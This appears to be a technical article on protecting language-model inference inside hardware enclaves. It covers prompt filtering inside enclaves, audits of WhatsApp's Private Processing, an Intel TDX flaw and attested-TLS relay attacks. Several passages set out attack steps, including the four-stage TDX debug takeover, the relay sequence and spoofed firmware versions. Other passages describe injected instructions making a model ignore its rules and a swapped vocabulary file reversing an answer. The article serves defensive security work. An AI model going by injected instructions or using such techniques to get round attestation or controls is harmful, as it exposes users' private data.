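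Long prompts may be a worse problem inside an enclave, because memory is often scarcer there. In TZ-LLM, the decoder takes memory from other apps, so one long prompt could slow down the whole device. The enclave can prevent this by limiting the length of prompts and answers before it sets aside memory. With a limit of 4,096 tokens for the whole conversation, the cache can't exceed about 134 megabytes. A compromised operating system could still refuse to run the decoder, but a stranger couldn't exhaust the decoder's memory by sending a long email.

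### Filtering encrypted prompts

A service normally checks prompts for attacks before they reach the model. If the user encrypts a prompt so that only the enclave can read it, a filter outside the enclave cannot check it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the provider decrypts the prompt before passing it to the enclave. This would let ordinary filters work, but the provider could read every prompt.

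The filters must therefore run inside the enclave to keep the text private. A standard DeBERTa classifier has about 184 million weights, so it would take about 15% as much memory as Llama 3.2 1B at the same precision. The filter may also have its own tokenizer, which could leak the text through its memory accesses even if the main tokenizer uses oblivious lookups.

Updating a filter is more complicated too. If the filter is part of the measured code, each update changes the measurement, so the key server has to accept the new version and eventually reject the old one.

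The company also learns less about new attacks. Apple's Private Cloud Compute releases only pre-approved fields from its logs, according to Sentry. A count of blocked prompts might show that attacks had increased, but not what the attackers wrote. Users could volunteer examples, but they probably don't notice the most successful attacks.

### What hardening has achieved

Apple and Google both used the decoder with the Dolby bug, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Apple compiled it with a setting that checks whether each write stays within its buffer. Project Zero has not managed to exploit the bug on a Mac or iPhone.

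Another protection, memory tagging, labels pieces of memory and blocks many attempts to access the wrong piece. It wouldn't have stopped the Dolby attack, because the decoder divides up its own memory without using those labels. It could have made the driver bug harder to exploit, but Pixel phones enable tagging only for people who turn on Advanced Protection.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust perform many bounds checks automatically, and Project Zero recommends them for vulnerable drivers. However, they can't catch every mistake. The faulty code in Private Cloud Compute was written in Swift, which is designed to be memory-safe but can't determine which folders a program should be allowed to write to.

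Developers also use fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs to find crashes. Google fuzzes many media decoders, but as far as Project Zero knows, Google's testing for Pixel phones didn't include Dolby's decoder. Project Zero also doubts that fuzzing would have found this bug. Developers can at least fuzz an enclave's parser outside the enclave, where crashes are easier to study.

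Separating the parser from the model limits the damage from any remaining bugs. A small compartment could decode a picture and pass exactly 150,528 bytes of colour values to the model's compartment, which would reject any other length. An attacker who took over the first compartment could still send a misleading picture but would need another bug to reach the weights.

The boundary has to be strict to give much protection. Android ran the Dolby decoder in a restricted process, but the Pixel 9 didn't filter the requests this process could make to the kernel. Project Zero estimates that a filter would have added at least a month of work to building the attack. Android could also stop running rarely used decoders on messages that the user hasn't opened. Project Zero expects this to prevent the worst consequences of bugs in those decoders, although a user could still open a hostile file.

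None of this stops a model from following a hidden instruction, so developers also need to limit what its output can trigger. An assistant that reads email could draft a reply but need the user's approval to send it, and a voice command to unlock a door could require a passcode. Ordinary code has to enforce these rules, because an injected instruction could make the model ignore them. A compromised operating system can't easily disable that code if it runs inside the enclave, but it can bypass the check if it can send the email or unlock the door itself.

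## Audits and code reviews of deployed systems

A laboratory attack usually shows that one mechanism can fail, often on a machine the researchers set up themselves. Companies also hire reviewers to read the code and settings of a finished system, where a configuration mistake can do as much damage as a processor flaw.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. But summarising a long group chat may take a larger model than a phone can run. Meta therefore built Private Processing, which runs language models in server enclaves that use AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. The app checks an attestation report before it sends any messages to an enclave.

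Meta paid the security firm Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses in WhatsApp Private Processing before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 person-weeks of work in February 2025, half on the infrastructure and half on the design and code. The reviewers had the source code and access to running machines, and they treated Meta employees with physical access as possible attackers.

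Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues. The reviewers returned twice that spring to check Meta's fixes.

| Severity | Fixed | Partly fixed | Not fixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

Hess and colleagues name five of the high-severity issues as resolved, so the two partial fixes must be among the other three: the app accepted reports from machines that Meta didn't own, outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's software from public source code, and the language-model servers didn't verify the GPU's attestation. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) now describes a GPU check and says the virtual machine shuts down if the check fails.

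The reviewers found no sign that Meta could see users' messages during processing or that the system kept them afterwards. But they didn't test physical attacks or thoroughly analyse the open-source software that runs the language models, so the audit covers the decoder much less well than the system around it.

One of the informational issues was that tokenization might leak messages through the processor's cache. Hornetz and colleagues later used this type of leak to read prompts inside Intel's enclaves. They didn't attack WhatsApp, which uses AMD's enclaves, but the informational rating now looks too low because it was based on attacks demonstrated by early 2025.

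### Data loaded after the measurement

Suppose that an enclave runs a program P, which also reads a settings file S. If the attestation measurement is

M = H(P),

where H is the hash function, then M stays the same whatever S contains. A host that replaces S can change what the enclave does without changing the report.

Private Processing loaded a file of environment variables, which are settings that Linux passes to programs, after the hardware had taken the measurement used for attestation. One such variable makes Linux load an extra code library when a program starts. Trail of Bits explains in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* that a malicious insider at Meta could have used this variable to run code that logged every message, while phones continued to accept the attestation.

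Developers can include the settings in the hash or treat them as hostile. If they include them, every change of settings produces a new measurement that clients must accept. Meta instead limited which characters the settings may contain and blocked dangerous settings. This keeps the measurement stable, but it relies on Meta's developers having thought of every dangerous setting.

The reviewers found that the measurement similarly didn't cover the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware the machine has. The hypervisor supplies these tables, so it could have described a fake device and had the virtual machine grant that device access to protected memory. Meta added a bootloader that checks the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

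Trail of Bits warned that other companies would probably make the same mistakes. In March 2026, GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) listed an ACPI flaw in Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems for running applications in confidential virtual machines. ACPI tables can contain small programs that the Linux kernel runs, so a host could run its own code inside the enclave.

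### A patch level on the firmware's own word

The WhatsApp app also tried to reject servers with outdated AMD firmware, but it read the version number from the attestation report. The firmware fills in that number, so an attacker who had taken over an old version could make it report a newer version number.

AMD's certificates are a better source for the firmware version than the server's own report. Each chip makes its signing key from its firmware version numbers and a built-in secret, and AMD issues a certificate for that key that states the versions. Suppose WhatsApp requires version 20 and a server runs version 10, which has a known flaw. An attacker who compromises the firmware can make it write "24" in its report, but the certificate for its key still states version 10.

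The corrected app reads the version from the certificate and rejects the server. Without this correction, following the advice to refuse outdated firmware would not have protected against an attacker who had already exploited that firmware.

The app's code contains the minimum version, so Meta can raise it only by updating the app. Hess and colleagues recommend installing AMD's firmware fixes as soon as AMD discloses a flaw. Meta couldn't have done that for Mior, which became widely known before all the firmware fixes were due.

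Neither fault requires new hardware research to find or exploit. Schlüter and colleagues had to learn how AMD's chips route memory traffic, whereas Trail of Bits had to ask which data the measurement covered and who supplied the version number. Answering these questions requires access to a company's private settings, which an academic team would rarely get.

### Google's review of Intel TDX

Google worked with Intel in mid-2025 to examine the TDX module, the software at the core of Intel's server enclaves. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, focused on version 1.5, which lets a cloud company move a running virtual machine to another server. Live migration and other new features added 34,862 lines of code to the module, nearly twice the size of TZ-LLM's secure world without llama.cpp and OpenSSL.

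The reviewers read the functions that a hypervisor can call, ran two automated code analysers, which found little, and built a toolkit for testing attacks on a real TDX machine. Side channels that reveal a virtual machine's memory accesses were out of scope, so the reviewers couldn't have found TDXRay's attack on the tokenizer.

They found five vulnerabilities. Four could leak the TDX module's own memory and scored 4.1 to 4.4 out of 10. The fifth scored 7.9 and let a hypervisor take over a virtual machine completely, in four stages:

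1. The TDX module begins to import a virtual machine from another server. It checks that debugging is off.
2. The hypervisor interrupts the import and calls a different function, one meant for setting up new virtual machines. That function is allowed to turn debugging on.
3. The function changes the setting, then finds an error in the hypervisor's other instructions and stops. It doesn't undo the change.
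4. The import continues without checking the setting again.

The hypervisor can then read everything in the virtual machine. It needs only one server, because it can start a migration, never finish it, and read the memory while the virtual machine keeps running. The customer may already have checked a valid attestation report by then.

Fabricked, Mior and DDRop also ended by turning on debugging. Each of the four attacks breaks a different part of the system, but the debug setting gives the attacker complete access each time, which makes it an attractive target.

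Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state that blocks the other function once an import has begun. It released the fixes between September and December 2025, and planned to let customers verify them through attestation after publishing the flaws in February 2026. The attack works only on virtual machines that allow migration, so a customer can also avoid it by rejecting any attestation report that shows migration enabled. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the flaws against its customers.

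### What AI added to the search

Swidowski and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to search the code for variants of known bugs. They used NotebookLM, a Google tool for asking questions about documents, to navigate Intel's long specifications. Help with reading across a large system is useful because a flaw like the one above involves two functions that each look reasonable until somebody considers calling one in the middle of the other.

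The five vulnerabilities came from people and several tools working together. The total therefore doesn't measure how many Gemini could have found alone.

AI played a larger part in Stefan Esser's search for bugs in Apple's exclaves. Google had Intel's source code and Intel's help, which an attacker wouldn't normally have. A company that runs a model over its enclave's source code before release should have an advantage over outsiders who start from the compiled program.

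### How much one review misses

Microsoft and Intel had already reviewed TDX 1.5 with live migration and found several vulnerabilities. Google's team still found one that completely defeated TDX's protection in the version then in use. A clean review of an enclave would therefore be weak evidence that it had no serious flaws.

A second audit of WhatsApp's system, NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), covers the message summarisation service that runs on Private Processing. *Writing Help*, from heise online, adds NCC Group's 21 findings to Trail of Bits' 28 for a total of 49, which counts twice any issue that both firms found.

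The overlap between two audits would help to estimate what both missed. If two teams search independently, find a and b issues, and have m in common, a rough estimate of the total is

N = a × b / m.

If 14 issues appeared in both audits, which had 28 and 21 findings, the estimated total would be 42 issues, of which the teams had found 35. If only 7 appeared in both, the estimate would be 84, of which they had found 42. The estimate tends to be too low because both teams find the easy bugs, and it works poorly when the audits cover different parts of a system, as these partly did.

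Published audits are also a selected sample, because the company decides whether to hire reviewers, what they may examine and whether to release the report. Meta released its audit after fixing most of the serious problems, but a company with worse results could keep them private.

### A genuine enclave on the wrong machine

Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's attestation reports originally contained nothing to show that they were new. Someone who broke into an enclave once could have saved its report and encryption keys, then impersonated it indefinitely. Meta added to each report a random number, or nonce, that the phone chooses for each connection. An old report contains the wrong nonce, so the phone rejects it.

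A nonce alone doesn't show who is at the other end of the connection. An attacker can relay it to a genuine enclave, as Sardar (2026) explained to internet engineers in July:

1. The client tries to connect to an enclave and sends a nonce. The attacker intercepts the connection.
2. The attacker passes the nonce to a genuine enclave.
3. The enclave returns a new, valid report that contains the nonce, and the attacker forwards it.
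4. The client accepts the report and sends its data, encrypted with a key that the attacker knows.

The affected systems use TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. In the handshake that starts a TLS connection, the client sends gˣ and the server sends gʸ, where x and y are secret numbers. Both can calculate gˣʸ, but somebody who sees only the two messages can't. The client and server use gˣʸ to create the keys that protect the rest of the connection.

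Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this process. To stop relays, the report must contain something that ties it to the connection. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) list seven ways to do this during the handshake and test each with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

| What the report contains | Where developers used it |
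|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | None listed |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | None listed |
| An "early exporter", which TLS calculates from the start of the handshake | None listed |
| The server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Meta's updated specification, Contrast, Cocos AI and a Confidential Computing Consortium project |
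| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | A draft internet standard |

None of the seven methods prevented relays. They put only public values in the report, and the key that encrypts the user's data doesn't exist until the handshake is over. Sardar and colleagues propose tying the report to an earlier key, but they doubt that any report made during the handshake can be tied firmly to the final key.

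### How serious the relay problem is

The simple relay above wouldn't work against Meta or Contrast, because their reports also include the server's public key. The attacker would need the matching private key, which should stay inside the enclave. The attacks ProVerif found on these systems assume that this key has leaked.

That assumption is fairly easy to meet, because the key can come from a machine that the attacker owns. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that Contrast accepted a valid report from any machine with the expected software and firmware. Someone who could intercept a customer's connection therefore had to break only one such machine's enclave, wherever it was. They could buy a server and attack it at home with an interposer costing a few hundred dollars, so guards around the customer's real server would not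 stop them.

Trail of Bits had identified half of this problem in its audit in early 2025, when it criticised WhatsApp for not tying attestation to Meta's own machines. Meta has since published a list of authorised machines in an external log. If the app rejects reports from machines that aren't on the list, an attacker has to break one of Meta's servers instead of any server. That is a substantial improvement, though it wouldn't stop an insider.

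Sardar and colleagues point out that commercial audits often don't include formal analysis and can miss subtle protocol flaws. Formal analysis can also miss problems. Their model is limited to connections in which only the server proves its identity, and no proof about a protocol would have revealed WhatsApp's unmeasured settings file.

The flaw they found in attested TLS has a severity score of 7.5, while Fabricked has 5.9 and TEE.fail has no score. From this comparison they conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this, because TEE.fail is unscored only because the chipmakers treat physical attacks as out of scope, and a relay may need a physical attack to get the key.

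Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines saying that the core of confidential computing is broken. It argues that the researchers broke a method of setting up connections and left the hardware and attestation intact. Anjuna sells a competing design, but it is right about where the flaw lies. The flaw can still send a user's messages to the wrong machine.

### Replies and repairs

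Cocos AI, a platform for computing on private data in enclaves, acknowledged the flaw and described planned changes in *TLS and TEEs*. It disclosed two more flaws in August 2026, both rated 9.1. One let its software accept an AMD report that lacked the connection data.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, shut down its project in July, and the engineers behind the draft standard withdrew it the next day. Privasys, another affected company, moved to a different design in September. Edgeless Systems published an advisory listing versions of Contrast before 1.16.0 as vulnerable, but Sardar and colleagues wrote in September that Contrast and Meta's system were both still vulnerable. The researchers' list of public acknowledgements doesn't include Meta.

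Antipov (2026), in *Защищенные чаты WhatsApp и скрытая подмена серверов*, reports no known attacks on real systems and passes on the researchers' main advice to attest after the handshake. By then both sides share a secret key, and the enclave can put a value derived from it in the attestation report. An attacker who sits between two connections has a different key for each, so a report from one doesn't match the other. Trail of Bits had recommended this kind of design.

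*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no changes to the server's TLS software. This method puts a hash of gʸ in the report after the enclave's kernel has confirmed that gʸ came from a connection on that machine. This value is public, which Sardar and colleagues consider inadequate. But y is new for every connection, so an attacker would have to steal it while the connection was being made, which is harder than stealing a key that the enclave reuses.

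*TEE Anchor* (2026) adds proof of which organisation owns a machine. This would block both relays that use an attacker's own server and "diversion" attacks, which send a client to a different genuine enclave. The customer still has to trust that organisation to keep attackers away from its hardware.

### What applies to a user's own device

When a phone decodes text for its own user, no remote client has to verify that the enclave is genuine. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that AI features in messaging apps are less concerning when the device does all the computing. The messages then never cross a network, so nobody can relay them to the wrong server, though malware on the phone remains a threat.

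Remote attestation still matters when a company's key server decides whether to give a device the weights. If the server encrypts the decryption key for the weights so that only the enclave that produced the attestation report can read it, a pirate gains nothing by relaying messages. But a pirate who extracts the enclave's private key from one genuine phone can decrypt the weights and copy them to any number of other devices.

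An app may also need to check that the enclave it is using is on the same device. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a test in which two enclave programs each derive a key from the secret of the machine they run on. One encrypts a nonce and the other decrypts it. If malware has passed the request to an enclave on another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

The measurement gap applies most directly to an AI decoder. A decoder on a phone loads its weights, settings and vocabulary from storage that the normal operating system controls. If the measurement covers the program but not the vocabulary file, an attacker could swap the entries for " safe" and " unsafe" in the detokenizer's table. The unmodified model would still choose the right token, but the unmodified program would convert it to the wrong word, and the user would read the opposite of the answer. The enclave can prevent this by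 checking a signature on every file, including small data files that are easy to overlook.

Phones don't migrate virtual machines, so the worst TDX flaw can't occur on them in that form. But the operating system may pause a phone's decoder halfway through loading a model or restoring a conversation to use the processor for another task. If the operating system can call another of the decoder's functions during the pause, the decoder has to check its settings again before it continues.
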